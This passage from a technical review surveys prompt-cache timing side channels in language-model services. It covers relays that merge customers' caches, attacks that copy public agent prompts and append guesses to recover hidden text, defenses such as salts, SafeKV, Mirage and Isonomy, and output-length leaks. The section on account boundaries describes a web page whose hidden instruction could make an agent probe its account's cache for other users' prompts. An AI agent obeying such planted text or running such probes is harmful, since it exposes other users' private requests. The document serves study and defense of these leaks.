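When one account repeated prompts directly on Groq, hits unexpectedly took longer on average than misses (0.766 seconds against 0.460), although the token counts confirmed that caching worked. The test still detected a difference because Fahey's version checks for one in either direction. A few very slow replies could have raised the average even if most hits were fast. Requests may also have queued for the machine that held the cached text.

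The paper's text also gives the p-values for direct access by different customers as 0.13 to 0.69, but its table lists 0.0083 for Groq. In the table, 0.13 belongs to OpenAI's test within one account. I still accept the finding that Groq kept direct customers' caches separate. No replies in that test reported cached tokens, and across the six comparisons that should show no sharing, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 5 percent of the time.

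Fahey contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025 and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation and got no response.

### Where relays merge their customers

Comparing requests that use OpenRouter's own credentials with those that use customers' keys leaves some doubt about the cause, because the two kinds of request may also differ in routing, scheduling and capacity. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used reported token counts instead of timing to try to find the exact step at which a relay stops distinguishing between senders.

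The basic test takes four requests. Customer A sends a long random prompt, customer B sends the same prompt, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated one. The counts of cached tokens look like 0, 1408, 1408, 0 if the two customers share a cache, and 0, 0, 1408, 0 if they don't. A's repeat shows that the provider did cache the prompt, so a zero for B's first request indicates separate caches rather than no caching. B's unrelated prompt checks that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every request.

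The researchers ran this on five open-source programs for operating a relay: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. None of them ties a customer to a particular provider key by default. When two customers shared a key, all five programs let one read the other's cached prompts, both on OpenAI and on Anthropic. Buying more keys does not necessarily fix this, because three of the programs choose a key separately for each request, so extra keys spread each customer's text over more caches.

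At one unnamed provider, Sun and colleagues then separately varied the account and a request label that marks which cache to use. When both were the same, B hit A's cached text in all five trials. When either one differed, B hit it in none of five, while A's own repeats still hit. So a relay could prevent its customers from hitting each other's cached text at that provider if it passed on a separate label for each customer and nothing further along the route removed it.

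Relays often fail to keep their customers' caches separate. In one version of Sub2API, the component for OpenAI-style requests passed along whatever label the customer had sent, so two customers with the same label shared a cache. In the same version, the component for xAI's Grok models made a new label for each customer, which kept their caches apart. Some relays also forward requests to other relays. In one test, the outer relay labeled its customers correctly, but the inner one overwrote the labels and merged the caches. Customers therefore can't reliably tell from a relay's name whether they share a cache, since this can differ between two models on the same service.

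Large relays also cannot get enough accounts to keep all their customers separate. OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization, each with its own cache. A relay with 1,000 customers and one Anthropic organization would have to put an average of ten customers in each workspace.

The leak Fahey had reported on OpenRouter was still present in the summer of 2026. On one route, customers using OpenRouter's credentials reused each other's cached text in all five trials, and customers using their own keys did so in none. The researchers also tested 24 of the 28 proprietary chat models that had appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 between July 26 and August 1. They found reuse between customers on at least one route for 12 models and none on the tested route for one. The results for the other 11 were unclear. The 12 models carried a third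 of the traffic to the 28 and about 7 percent of all traffic on the platform. These shares measure the models' popularity, not how many requests were exposed, because a model can have several routes and the study used only one pair of accounts. It is unclear whether OpenRouter has since separated its customers' caches.

The minimum length for caching does little to protect programming agents, whose prompts begin with long public instructions. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all had more than 1,024 tokens. An attacker can copy such an opening and add a guess after it.

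On one relay route, the researchers recovered eight unknown words in a row. Each word came from a known list of four, which made 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences. The experiment took 258 requests, including controls. Wider searches failed, mostly because some requests reached a machine without the cached text. The researchers found no stable route for recovering arbitrary text.

In this study, response times barely separated hits from misses in a leftover set of 380 replies, with a score of 0.518 where 0.5 is chance. But the replies were not streamed and the data lacked proper measurements of the first token, so this is weak evidence that a relay could stop the leak just by hiding the token counts. Fahey's Fireworks result suggests that hiding the counts would not be enough.

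### Who can share a cache today

Provider documentation from 2026 draws the line at an account or some part of one. Most of this table follows the survey of provider documents that Sun and colleagues made in August 2026:

| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organization |
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | Users of one workspace |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | Users in one organization |
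| Claude through Google Cloud | Users in one organization, or in one project |
| Google Gemini | Users of one project |

OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* and its original announcement both confirm the first row. The entry for Claude on Google Cloud has two answers because the survey gives the organization as the boundary, whereas Google's page on Anthropic's models limits each cache to one project. The two sources may be describing different products, since Anthropic lists one version on Google Cloud that it manages itself and another that Google manages.

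OpenAI now also addresses the problem within an account. An application can attach a cache key to each request, and OpenAI's current guide says that giving each customer a separate key helps prevent "cache-hit probing", which it describes as submitting candidate prompts and watching for hits. Fahey described the same key in 2025 as a routing hint that did not guarantee separation, and Sun and colleagues still classed it that way in August 2026, but the current guide says the key separates cache reuse between groups of requests. The key is optional, and the application or relay has to set it, so a user of someone else's chatbot cannot turn it on.

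The evidence for these policies is mostly the providers' own statements. The 2024 audit confirmed them for the chat models of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Fahey's direct tests did the same for OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks a year later. Of the seven providers that shared caches between strangers in 2024, Fahey retested only OpenAI and Fireworks. The OpenAI test used a chat model instead of the embedding model that had leaked. Sun and colleagues also saw signs that two teams shared cached text at one provider they reached directly, without a relay. They had given both teams' requests the same conversation identifier and did not test without it, so they report only an association.

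### Whether one customer can feel another's load

Customers with separate caches may still wait in the same queue. A cache hit then shortens the wait for whoever is behind it, and laboratory attacks have exploited this. Bowen Sun, first author on *KeyPooling*, and Chaowei Xiao tested whether a similar effect appears on the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They did not need a cache hit for this, because a customer who can't detect someone else's enormous prompt should not be able to detect that a smaller piece of work was skipped.

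In each trial, Sun and Xiao sent one request containing either 64 tokens or a very long prompt of fresh random text, with the choice made at random. They also sent 20 "listener" requests of 64 tokens each, four just before it and 16 within a few hundredths of a second after. At the running example's speed, a prompt of 98,304 tokens would occupy a machine for almost five seconds, and listener requests stuck behind it would be noticeably delayed.

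The table shows how well the first-token times revealed the long prompt. The last column gives the 95 percent upper bound on what a single listener sent afterward could detect:

| Service | Tokens in long prompt | Extra delay for that request | Advantage from its own time | Upper bound for a listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 131,072 | 1,405 ms | 0.997 | 0.019 |
| Google Gemini | 98,304 | 759 ms | 0.992 | 0.035 |
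| OpenAI | 98,304 | 381 ms | 0.793 | 0.037 |
| Google Gemini | 16,384 | 95 ms | 0.425 | 0.018 |
| OpenAI | 16,384 | 40 ms | 0.115 | 0.017 |

A request's own delay was easy to measure over the internet when the prompt was very long. If one of these services started sharing caches between customers again, a single probe could probably detect a cache hit of 100,000 tokens. Shorter hits would be harder to detect than in the laboratory because these services are so fast. OpenAI's model took 40 milliseconds to process the 16,384 tokens, or about 400,000 tokens a second, which is 20 times the speed in the running example. All three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) were small, and larger models would probably show longer delays.

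The listeners detected nothing. An upper bound of 0.037 means that a listener choosing between a long prompt and a short one would be right at most about 52 times in 100. Sun and Xiao use this bound to limit how much a cache hit can differ from a miss, by comparing each with no request at all. If neither differs from no request by more than 0.037, they differ from each other by at most 0.074. This assumes that the long prompt disturbs the listeners at least as much as a hit or a miss would.

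A null result of this kind limits the size of the average effect, but it does not rule out a large effect that occurs rarely. Suppose one listener in 100 is served by the same machine as the long prompt and waits a full second longer. That listener learns a great deal, but the advantage averaged over all listeners is only about 0.01, which is below every bound in the table. The researchers could not control which machine served a listener, and on a service with thousands of machines, most of their listeners may never have shared one with the long prompt.

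The researchers tried to bring the requests together by giving all of them the same cached opening, since OpenAI's service reuses a cached prefix only on a machine that holds it. The listeners still showed no effect beyond measurement noise. However, each service had only about 200 such trials, and the upper bound for OpenAI was 0.138, so a modest leak remains possible. The bounds are also looser for an attacker who combines all 16 listeners, reaching 0.17 in the first runs and about 0.06 in the longer ones. OpenAI's result at 16,384 tokens is inconclusive because the extra work was barely detectable even in the request's own time.

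I take the results as good evidence that an ordinary customer who sends requests at arbitrary moments learns almost nothing about other customers' traffic on these three services. They are much weaker evidence against an attacker who has found a way to share a machine with a chosen victim. The difference matters to Sun and Xiao because their defense, Isonomy, hides only the timing of the request that hits the cache and relies on the timing of other requests not revealing the hit. The results also don't show whether the services keep customers' caches separate, since the researchers never tried to hit another account's text.

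## Ways to hide cache hits and what they cost

A provider that wants to stop customers from detecting one another's cached text can stop sharing the cache between them, share only text it judges harmless, stop sharing a text once its reuse looks suspicious, or share everything and delay fast replies to try to make hits look like misses. The first three options remove some hits and leave the rest visible.

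### Separate caches

The usual way to separate caches is a salt, an extra value that the server mixes into the hash of a prompt's first block. Each block's hash depends on the one before it, so two requests with different salts have no hashes in common, even if their prompts are identical. The operator decides how widely cached blocks are shared by assigning one salt per account, per user or per request.

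An application can get much the same effect without server support. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* advises developers to put a hard-to-guess session identifier near the top of the prompt. In its example, the identifier follows the application's standing instructions, so users share only the cache for those instructions. A probing client could still tell that someone had used the application recently, but not what they had asked.

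The slowdown from giving each user a separate cache depends on whether users mostly repeat their own text or each other's. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of reuse in public collections of prompts. In one set of long chats, the reuse rate was 31 percent within users and 9 percent between them, so separate caches would keep most of the benefit. In a set of task prompts, the rate was 0 percent within users and 63 percent between them, so separate caches would lose all of it. In their server tests, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2 to 9 percent for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8 to 39 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one.

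### Sharing only what looks harmless

SafeKV, which Chu and colleagues built on SGLang, is designed to recover some of that reuse. It marks every new block as private, so that only the user who created it can hit it, and then checks in the background whether the block can be shared with everyone. Pattern-matching rules first look for details such as email addresses, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A language model with one billion parameters then looks for less obvious personal details, which takes about 0.12 seconds. If the result is uncertain, the service's main model rechecks the passage along with the recent conversation, which happens for fewer than 8 percent of requests. The block stays private until these checks finish, so the user never waits for them.

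A sensitive block becomes shareable only if every check misses it:

P(leak) = α₁ × α₂ × α₃

Each α is the share of sensitive blocks that a check misses, counting only those that got past the earlier checks. The rules were right on only 37 to 39 percent of the test samples, so detection depends mostly on the small model, which was right on about 97 percent. But the small model's accuracy dropped to roughly 50 percent on longer prompts with more context. DeepSeek-R1, the main model, stayed above 90 percent on those prompts, but it checks them only when the small model's confidence is low, so it doesn't catch mistakes the small model makes with high confidence.

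SafeKV also has a fallback that makes a shared block private again if someone seems to be probing it. The fallback divides the number of different users who hit the block by the number of hits. The paper gives two opposite rules for this ratio. In the design section, a sudden rise is suspicious, but in the security analysis, a persistently low value is. An attacker who probes repeatedly from one account lowers the ratio, while one who spreads the probes over many accounts raises it, so a rule based on only one of these signs would miss the other kind of attack.

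SafeKV had 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of giving each user a separate cache. The attacker could not reliably tell hits from misses on sensitive text in an average of more than 94 percent of the test windows. SafeKV leaves hits on harmless text visible by design, and this matters more than it may seem, as in the example of the law firm with another company's filings.

### Watching for reuse between users

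*CacheSolidarity* tracks who reuses cached text, regardless of its content. Each block in the cache records the user who created it and has a flag that is initially off. Suppose Ann sends a form letter with her name at the end, and Ben then sends the same letter with his own name. Ben's request reuses the blocks that the two letters share, and the system flags the last of them. From then on, only Ann can reuse her text beyond that point. If an attacker sends the letter with a guess at Ann's name, the server computes the name afresh whether the guess is right or wrong.

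The protection fails if the attacker's request arrives before Ben's and the attacker's first guess is correct. The paper estimates that this would expose about 3 percent of prompts containing personal details. Up to 1.35 percent more have such details in the first block, which has no earlier block to flag.

Those figures apply to an attacker who has to guess an unknown word. Someone who already has a document and wants to know whether anyone else has used it needs only one probe. Sun and Xiao tested that case with texts of 7,168 tokens while evaluating their own defense. The first probe had an advantage of 0.229, slightly below the 0.253 they measured with no defense. The flags can also leak information because they depend on what other users have sent. Sun and Xiao (2026) read them through timing in *Where the Savings Go*, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

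*CacheSolidarity* reports up to 70 percent more cache reuse and 30 percent lower latency than giving each user a separate cache. Its system was also faster than SafeKV, but that comparison needs care because the researchers had to write their own version of SafeKV, whose code was not public. The small model in their version shared a processor with the main model and took 2.6 seconds per check on average, compared with the 0.12 seconds Chu and colleagues had reported. On a server where the small model had its own processor, SafeKV's speed was much closer to CacheSolidarity's.

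### Isolating only when the gap is visible

CacheSolidarity can switch its protection off when load, hardware or short prompts make hits hard to recognize. Before deployment, the operator records hit and miss times for a range of prompt lengths and request rates. The system then computes how far the two distributions overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(f_hit(t), f_miss(t)) dt

Here f_hit and f_miss are the probability densities of the waiting times. The overlap is 1 if hits and misses take equally long and 0 if their times never coincide. While the service runs, the system looks up the overlap for the current load and prompt length and allows unrestricted sharing whenever the overlap exceeds a threshold the operator chose. It keeps the protection on for unmeasured combinations.

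The best possible observer of a single reply has an advantage of 1 − overlap, so a threshold of 60 percent tolerates an advantage of up to 0.4. In a ten-minute test with one 13-billion-parameter model, attacks stopped succeeding at about that threshold. But for services that need quick replies, the paper recommends 20 to 40 percent, which would tolerate advantages of 0.6 to 0.8, on the grounds that such services are usually busy and load hides most hits anyway. An attacker can wait for a quiet hour, though, and at a threshold of 20 percent the protection might stay off even then. All the speed results above come from runs with the threshold at 100 percent, where the protection never switches off.

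### Why random delay is not enough

Adding a random delay to every reply seems like an easy way to hide a hit. Suppose a hit saves δ = 0.02 seconds, which is 400 tokens in the running example, and the gateway adds delays that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 seconds. An attacker who averages n independent measurements has an advantage of

2Φ(δ√n / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

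| Independent measurements | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 0.68 |
| 1,600 | 0.95 |

The noise doesn't change the average difference of 0.02 seconds, and averaging n measurements shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. Doubling the noise therefore only makes the attacker take four times as many measurements. It also makes everyone else wait much longer. Because a delay can't be negative, a bell curve this wide needs an average of about 0.6 seconds, which is 30 times the saving it is supposed to hide.

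Another common choice is exponential delay, in which longer delays are progressively less likely. With an average delay of μ, a saving of δ and no other noise, one measurement gives an advantage of 1 − e^(−δ/μ). Reducing this to 0.1 requires an average delay of about 9.5 times the saving. Sun and Xiao measured 9 to 16 times on an idle server. Repetition helps the attacker even more here, because the attacker needs only one reply that arrives sooner than any miss could. Ten independent measurements raise the advantage from 0.1 to 0.65. Addagada had found 20 milliseconds of random noise sufficient in a simulation, but Sun and Xiao's attack still had an advantage above 0.98 with that much noise.

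These calculations assume independent measurements, but repeated probes often aren't independent, because the first one caches the guess. When Sun and Xiao sent eight copies from separate accounts within a few milliseconds, only one copy per machine was informative in nearly every trial. On average, fewer than two copies were informative with two machines, and two to three with four machines. Probes that wait in the same queue also share part of their error, which averaging cannot remove.

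Random delay gives some protection to a private message that someone sends once, but much less to instructions that an application sends repeatedly.

### Mirage: delaying replies under attack

Mirage, the system that Yan and Zhang added to SGLang, delays replies only when a user appears to be guessing how a sensitive prefix continues. It keeps a score for each logged-in user on each sensitive prefix. The score rises by 1 whenever the user sends a continuation that the system has not seen before, and it decays by 0.5% per second. Mirage delays replies only while the score is above 1, so the first guess, which brings it to 1, causes no delay. A second guess ten seconds later brings it to 1.95, and delays begin. After two guesses in immediate succession, the user has to stay idle for about 138 seconds before the delays end.

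During that time the gateway releases the first token at

max(actual time, Q)

where Q is slightly above the 97th percentile of recent cache-miss times for prompts of that length. Hits and nearly all misses then leave at the same moment. The gateway delays every later token by the same amount as the first. Otherwise, the tokens that the model wrote in the meantime would pour out together and give the hit away. The processor moves on to other work while the reply waits, so the delay takes no computing capacity.

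Yan and Zhang also tried a design with less overhead that drew each delay from recent miss times, so that a hit would look like a typical miss. It leaked because the misses in an attack were slower than typical ones, so the disguised hits still tended to arrive first. An observer who combined 20 measurements of each guess could put a random hit and a random miss in the right order 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. With the fixed floor Q, this fell to 53 percent. An observer who used the timing of every token reached up to 63 percent on the largest model, compared with 98 percent with no defense.

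The paper converts the 53 percent into a remaining advantage of about 0.06 and proves that R repeated measurements can raise an advantage of δ to at most 1 − (1 − δ)^R. It calls that growth negligible, but the bound is 0.71 when δ = 0.06 and R = 20. The experiment is more reassuring than the proof because the 53 percent already includes 20 repetitions.

In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the first token arrived after 150 milliseconds for an ordinary request for a sensitive prefix and after 418 milliseconds for a request during an attack. At high load, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did. Its weakness is that it doesn't delay an account's first guess. Each account has its own score, so an attacker with 50 accounts would get 50 undelayed guesses. When Sun and Xiao replayed Mirage's rules on their own measurements, the undelayed guess had an advantage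 of 0.241, while the upper bound for delayed guesses was 0.029. An operator can delay the first guess too, but then every request for a sensitive prefix takes about 417 milliseconds.

### Isonomy and the miss twin

Isonomy, Sun and Xiao's system, is built on vLLM and also protects against the first probe. It shares one cache among all users but treats each request as a separate group unless the customer puts several requests into a named group. When a request hits text that only other groups have cached, Isonomy uses the hit but conceals it.

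To hide cache hits, Isonomy works out when the reply to a request's "miss twin" would have been ready, and releases the real reply then. The miss twin is the same request, arriving at the same time among the same other requests, but allowed to reuse only its own group's text.

That moment depends on which machine the twin would have used and how long its queue was. In the running example, machine A holds the contract and has 0.2 seconds of other work waiting, while machine B is idle. The gateway sends a hit to A, where it is ready after 0.22 seconds, and a miss to B, where it takes 0.40 seconds. A defense based only on A's timing would hold the hit until a miss on A would have finished, at 0.60 seconds, and the attacker could then recognize hits because they were slower than misses. Isonomy repeats the routing decision as if the hidden text were not in the cache, which selects B, and releases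 the reply at 0.40 seconds. If A's queue were too long for the hit to be ready by then, Isonomy would discard the hit and run the request on B.

Sun and Xiao tested whether it matters which machine's replies are timed by deliberately timing the wrong one. Just after a second machine had rejoined the service, the upper bound on the attacker's advantage was 0.433 when they timed the wrong machine and 0.074 when they timed the right one. Under steady load, they could not detect a difference.

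The security definition compares the release time of a hit, Z_h, with that of its miss twin, Z_m. A defense is ε-secure if the total variation distance between the two is at most ε:

TV(Z_h, Z_m) = ½ ∫ |f_h(t) − f_m(t)| dt ≤ ε

This distance equals 1 minus the overlap that CacheSolidarity measures, so an observer of a single reply can have an advantage of at most ε. The definition holds constant anything the attacker would know in both cases.

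The twin never runs, so Isonomy needs another way to time it, and it has two.

**Prediction mode** reconstructs the steps in which the server would have processed the twin and estimates how long each would have taken. The estimate for a step depends on the number of tokens in it and their positions in their prompts, and is typically off by about 2 milliseconds. The sum of these estimates is the predicted time B. For hits and misses alike, Isonomy then picks a random release time a little after B and sends the reply at that time or when it is ready, whichever is later.

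The random part is designed so that small prediction errors do not show. Let F(r) be the probability that a miss is ready within r seconds of B, and let G(r) be the probability that the random release time falls within r seconds of B. A hit is ready early, so it leaves by r with probability G(r). A miss has to satisfy both conditions, so its probability is F(r) × G(r). Isonomy chooses G(r) = ε / (1 − F(r)), and the difference becomes

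G(r) − F(r)G(r) = G(r)(1 − F(r)) = ε

at every point in the range. The attacker therefore gains nothing by picking a clever cut-off. The guarantee requires hits to be ready before the range begins, which short hits sometimes are not.

**Execution mode** runs a stand-in for the twin instead of predicting it. The stand-in takes the twin's place in the queue and occupies as many token positions as the twin would have needed. The server fills those positions with work for other waiting requests where possible and with dummy tokens otherwise. The server sends the real reply when the stand-in finishes. This mode needs no estimate of how long each step takes, but dummy tokens waste computing time.

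The table gives throughput as a fraction of what the same two machines achieved with unprotected sharing:

| Method | Requests mostly reuse their own account's text | Requests often reuse documents from other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per account | 0.945 | 0.802 |
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| Isonomy, execution mode | 0.480 | 0.518 |
| No reuse at all | 0.381 | 0.434 |

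Prediction mode isolates every request, yet it outperforms separate caches because it still uses hits between accounts and holding a finished reply takes no processor time. In execution mode, 39 percent of the tokens the server computed in the first workload were dummies. When Sun and Xiao made each conversation its own group, so that it could reuse its own text without hiding the hits, dummies fell to 4 percent and throughput matched that of unprotected sharing.

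The estimated advantage was at most 0.07 in either mode, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. Both maximums come from 16,384-token hits, for which the study had few probes, and the upper bound for the 0.07 estimate was 0.175. The evidence is much stronger for 7,168-token hits, where thousands of probes gave estimates within 0.006 of zero and upper bounds no higher than 0.045. Mixture-of-experts models needed an extra fix because their speed also depends on the content of the text. Without the fix, the advantage in execution mode reached 0.87 on one such model. Making the dummy tokens repeat the hit's own text reduced this to 0.034 or less.

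### Who gets the time that a hit saves

Isonomy delays the reply to a request that hits the cache, but the hit also lets every request queued behind it start sooner. On an idle vLLM server, Sun and Xiao found that a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker who sent those requests can detect the hit from when they finish, even if the probe's own reply doesn't reveal it. Such an attack reached an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 against defenses that disguise only the hit itself.

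The attacker's requests have to queue on the same machine as the probe, and nobody else's request can arrive in the short interval between them. Isonomy is meant for services where customers cannot detect each other's load, and the tests of three commercial services suggest that their customers cannot. That assumption could easily fail on a small service with one or two machines.

*Where the Savings Go* also proves the more general result that any speedup customers can notice leaks information. If a service allows an advantage of at most ε, then a customer's gain from text that k other accounts have cached is at most roughly proportional to k × ε. With no leakage, only the provider benefits, by serving more requests with the same machines. Isonomy comes close to this case. On eight machines, it delayed the typical hit by 0.28 seconds and left the typical miss unchanged.

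Sun and Xiao's two papers give different advice. *Where the Savings Go* tells providers that need isolation to use separate salts for people who don't trust each other, while Isonomy shares the cache and delays replies. Salting is safer when the operator hasn't tested whether customers can detect each other's load.

### Is an account a small enough boundary?

Commercial providers mostly share a cache only within an account or part of one, which assumes that the people using it are allowed to learn about each other's requests. Sun and Xiao argue that this gives an API key too much power, because a key should let its holder send requests and charge them to the account without revealing anything about what others have sent with it.

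They concede that the distinction matters little when one person writes every request and is the only one to read the replies. It matters more with agents, which send requests that nobody reviews and can pass on what they learn over the network. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page could make an agent probe the cache for other work in the same account. A stolen key would expose the owner's prompts as well as run up a bill. The customers of a relay may also share an account with strangers.

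Separate caches per account don't stop any of these attackers. With the probe inside the victim's account, the upper bound on its advantage was 0.263, compared with 0.285 for unprotected sharing. The problem is already real with relays. The case about agents is weaker for now, because Sun and Xiao describe what a hijacked agent could do, not an incident in which one did it. An agent that can read the company's files directly also has little need to guess their contents through the cache.

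If every request had its own salt, a conversation could no longer reuse its own cached history, and most of the benefit of caching would disappear. Using one salt per end user or conversation avoids most of that loss, but the application has to supply the salt because the provider sees only the account.

### Counts, bills and other leaks

Delaying responses does not hide a cache hit if the cached-token count or the bill reveals it. Isonomy therefore reports and bills each request as if it had missed the cache, so customers pay full price for text that the server did not have to process. Any rate limit that discounts cached tokens must also treat hidden hits as misses.

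Yan and Zhang's Mirage collects the replies to simultaneous guesses during an attack and releases them in random order, so that the order doesn't reveal a hit. A warm cache can also change the wording of a reply. Adding a delay would not fix this, and Isonomy leaves it out of scope.

### What serving software offers today

Operators can already use salts. *CacheSolidarity* says vLLM added an optional salt after the public vulnerability report CVE-2025-46570 described the timing leak. By default, vLLM still shares the cache among everyone on the server. SGLang and the hosting company Fireworks also let a client restrict cache reuse, down to a single request. NVIDIA suggests turning off prefix caching for sensitive applications, and it advises operators to watch for bursts of nearly identical prompts.

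SafeKV, CacheSolidarity, Mirage and Isonomy are research prototypes. An operator who wants protection now has to set the salts.

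## What the speed and length of generation reveal

A network observer can measure how long the model takes to write each reply, even when the service gives every user a separate cache. That time depends on the number of tokens in the reply and, on servers that try to write several tokens at once, on how predictable the text is.

### Counting tokens with a clock

A reply of N tokens has N − 1 gaps after the first token, so if the gaps are all about equally long, the observer can work out the length:

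N = 1 + (total time − time to first token) / time per token

In the running example, this gives 1 + 5.98 / 0.02 = 300 tokens, with or without a cache hit. But some services send the whole reply at once instead of streaming it, so the observer has to guess the time to first token. An observer who wrongly assumes a cache hit will count 319 tokens instead of 300.

Output length is far easier to infer from timing than input length. On the example's server, 20 extra tokens in a reply add as much time as 8,000 extra tokens in a prompt.

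Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, tested whether the time per token is regular enough for an attacker to infer the number of tokens from the generation time. For models on their own machine, the correlation between the two was at least 0.987. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they timed over the internet, it was only 0.37. GPT-4o's time per token varied by more than a factor of two, while the network delay varied by about 30 percent, so most of the noise came from OpenAI's servers. An attacker can correct for some of it by sending a request every minute to measure the service's current speed.

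### How length gives away a label

A token count matters only if it is related to something secret. Suppose a company uses a model to label customers' messages as complaints or other mail and to explain each label. If the explanations average 60 tokens for complaints and 40 for other mail, then at 50 tokens per second complaints take 0.4 seconds longer on average, and an observer who knows the task can guess the label from the timing.

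Zhang and colleagues looked for such differences in 12 tasks, each with two possible labels. In one, the model had to decide whether two arguments took a similar stance, and Google's Gemma2-9B wrote longer explanations when it decided that they did not. Each prompt included worked examples for the model to imitate. The attacker sent 200 inputs to learn a token-count cut-off that varied with input length, then guessed the labels of 200 new inputs. The score was precision, the share of guesses for each label that were right, averaged over the two labels. Random guessing gives 50 percent.

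The examples in the prompt strongly affected precision. When the examples explained both labels at equal length, Zhang and colleagues reached an average precision of 63 to 67 percent on Gemma2-9B. Precision rose by about 15 points when the label that already drew longer explanations also had the longer examples, and fell to 55 percent when the other label had them. One task stayed near 50 percent throughout.

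The paper's figures above 70 percent therefore come from prompts that amplify the leak. With such prompts and exact token counts, average precision on five tasks ranged from 72.3 percent for Llama-3.2-3B to 93.1 percent for GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4o at 86.9 percent. Using response times instead of token counts lowered precision by only 3.5 points on Gemma2-9B, which ran on a local machine. The attack on GPT-4o over the internet reached 74.7 percent, an advantage of about 0.5 if the two labels are equally common. A developer could easily write such a prompt by accident, for instance by explaining only the rejections at length.

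### How length gives away a language

Translation services leak information through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary reflects the text used to build it, so a sentence may need many more tokens in one language than in another. With tokenizers designed mainly for English, some languages need up to 13 times as many.

The observer can see the sizes of the encrypted request and reply and estimate the token count from how long the reply takes. Zhang and colleagues combined two ratios, output bytes per token and output bytes per input byte. They recorded both for 1,000 sentences in each target language, then tried to identify the language from 50 of a user's requests. The tests used three translation models, with a client in Ohio and a server in Oregon.

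For translations from English, the attack identified the target language with an average precision of 83.2 percent for Tower, 75.8 percent for M2M100 and 81.3 percent for MBart50, almost the same as with exact token counts. For Tower, precision was 100 percent for Chinese, Russian and Korean but only 52 percent for Spanish, because the attack confused Spanish with related languages.

These results depend on watching the same user repeatedly. In the Tower tests with exact counts, precision was 48 percent after one request, 66.3 percent after ten and 82.5 percent after fifty. The results also relied heavily on sizes. Either ratio alone gave about 70 percent, and only the bytes per token depend on timing. The server handled one request at a time, which kept its speed steadier than it would be on a busy commercial service.

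### What hidden reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that most major providers withhold this text but charge for it, and gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. At the running example's speed, that many tokens would delay the visible answer by 52 seconds. For R reasoning tokens,

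time to first visible token = time to first token + R × time per token

If the service streams the answer, the observer can separately estimate the amount of hidden reasoning, R, from the initial wait and the answer's length from the timing of the output that follows. If the answer arrives all at once, the observer can measure only their sum, and a 20-token difference between two labels is easily lost when R varies by hundreds of tokens.

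The amount of reasoning a model does can indicate how hard the question is. *ZebraLogic* (2025) gave logic puzzles to two versions of OpenAI's o1 and found that the number of hidden tokens grew with the number of possible solutions, so a longer wait suggested a harder puzzle. The two versions averaged 5,145 and 5,346 hidden tokens, about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o wrote.

A single response time is a noisy measurement. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the same model used different amounts of reasoning on the same question across runs, and a stable estimate took 5 to 18 runs even at the lower sampling temperatures. A network observer usually sees a question only once. Models also differ in how much their reasoning length depends on the problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more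 wrong answers in some models, as one would expect if they reasoned longer on harder problems, while in others length and accuracy were unrelated.

The user's choice of model may affect the wait more than the question does. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that average reasoning tokens per request differed by a factor of around a hundred across five commercial model families set to light reasoning. An observer would have to know the model and its reasoning setting before inferring anything about the question from a long pause.

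Hidden reasoning thus makes difficulty easier to infer and can make labels harder to infer. None of these studies repeated the label attack on a model with hidden reasoning, so how well it would work there is unknown. Length still carries information in newer systems. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) links the kind of prompt to how much a model writes and how long it spends writing.

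### Measuring length from the next processor

An attacker can sometimes measure generation time without seeing the network or having an account with the service. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied an attacker who rents one graphics processor in a machine while the victim's model runs on another. The victim keeps part of the model in the machine's main memory, which lets the model run on a graphics processor whose own memory is too small to hold it. While the model generates text, its processor keeps writing to main memory. The attacker times reads from their own part of main memory, and these reads stay slow until the reply is finished.

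When the researchers controlled the reply lengths, the attacker's estimates ranked the replies by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 across five models. When replies ended naturally, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker could not tell where one reply ended and the next began. On the three larger models, the complete attack worked in six of nine runs, and it needed pauses of about two seconds between requests.

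The same measurement could reveal whether the model had refused to answer, which suggests that the user asked for something forbidden:

| Model | Result of guessing refusals from duration |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.5% balanced accuracy on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% and 82% in two runs, third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | at chance in one run, two runs failed |
| Mistral-7B | no signal |

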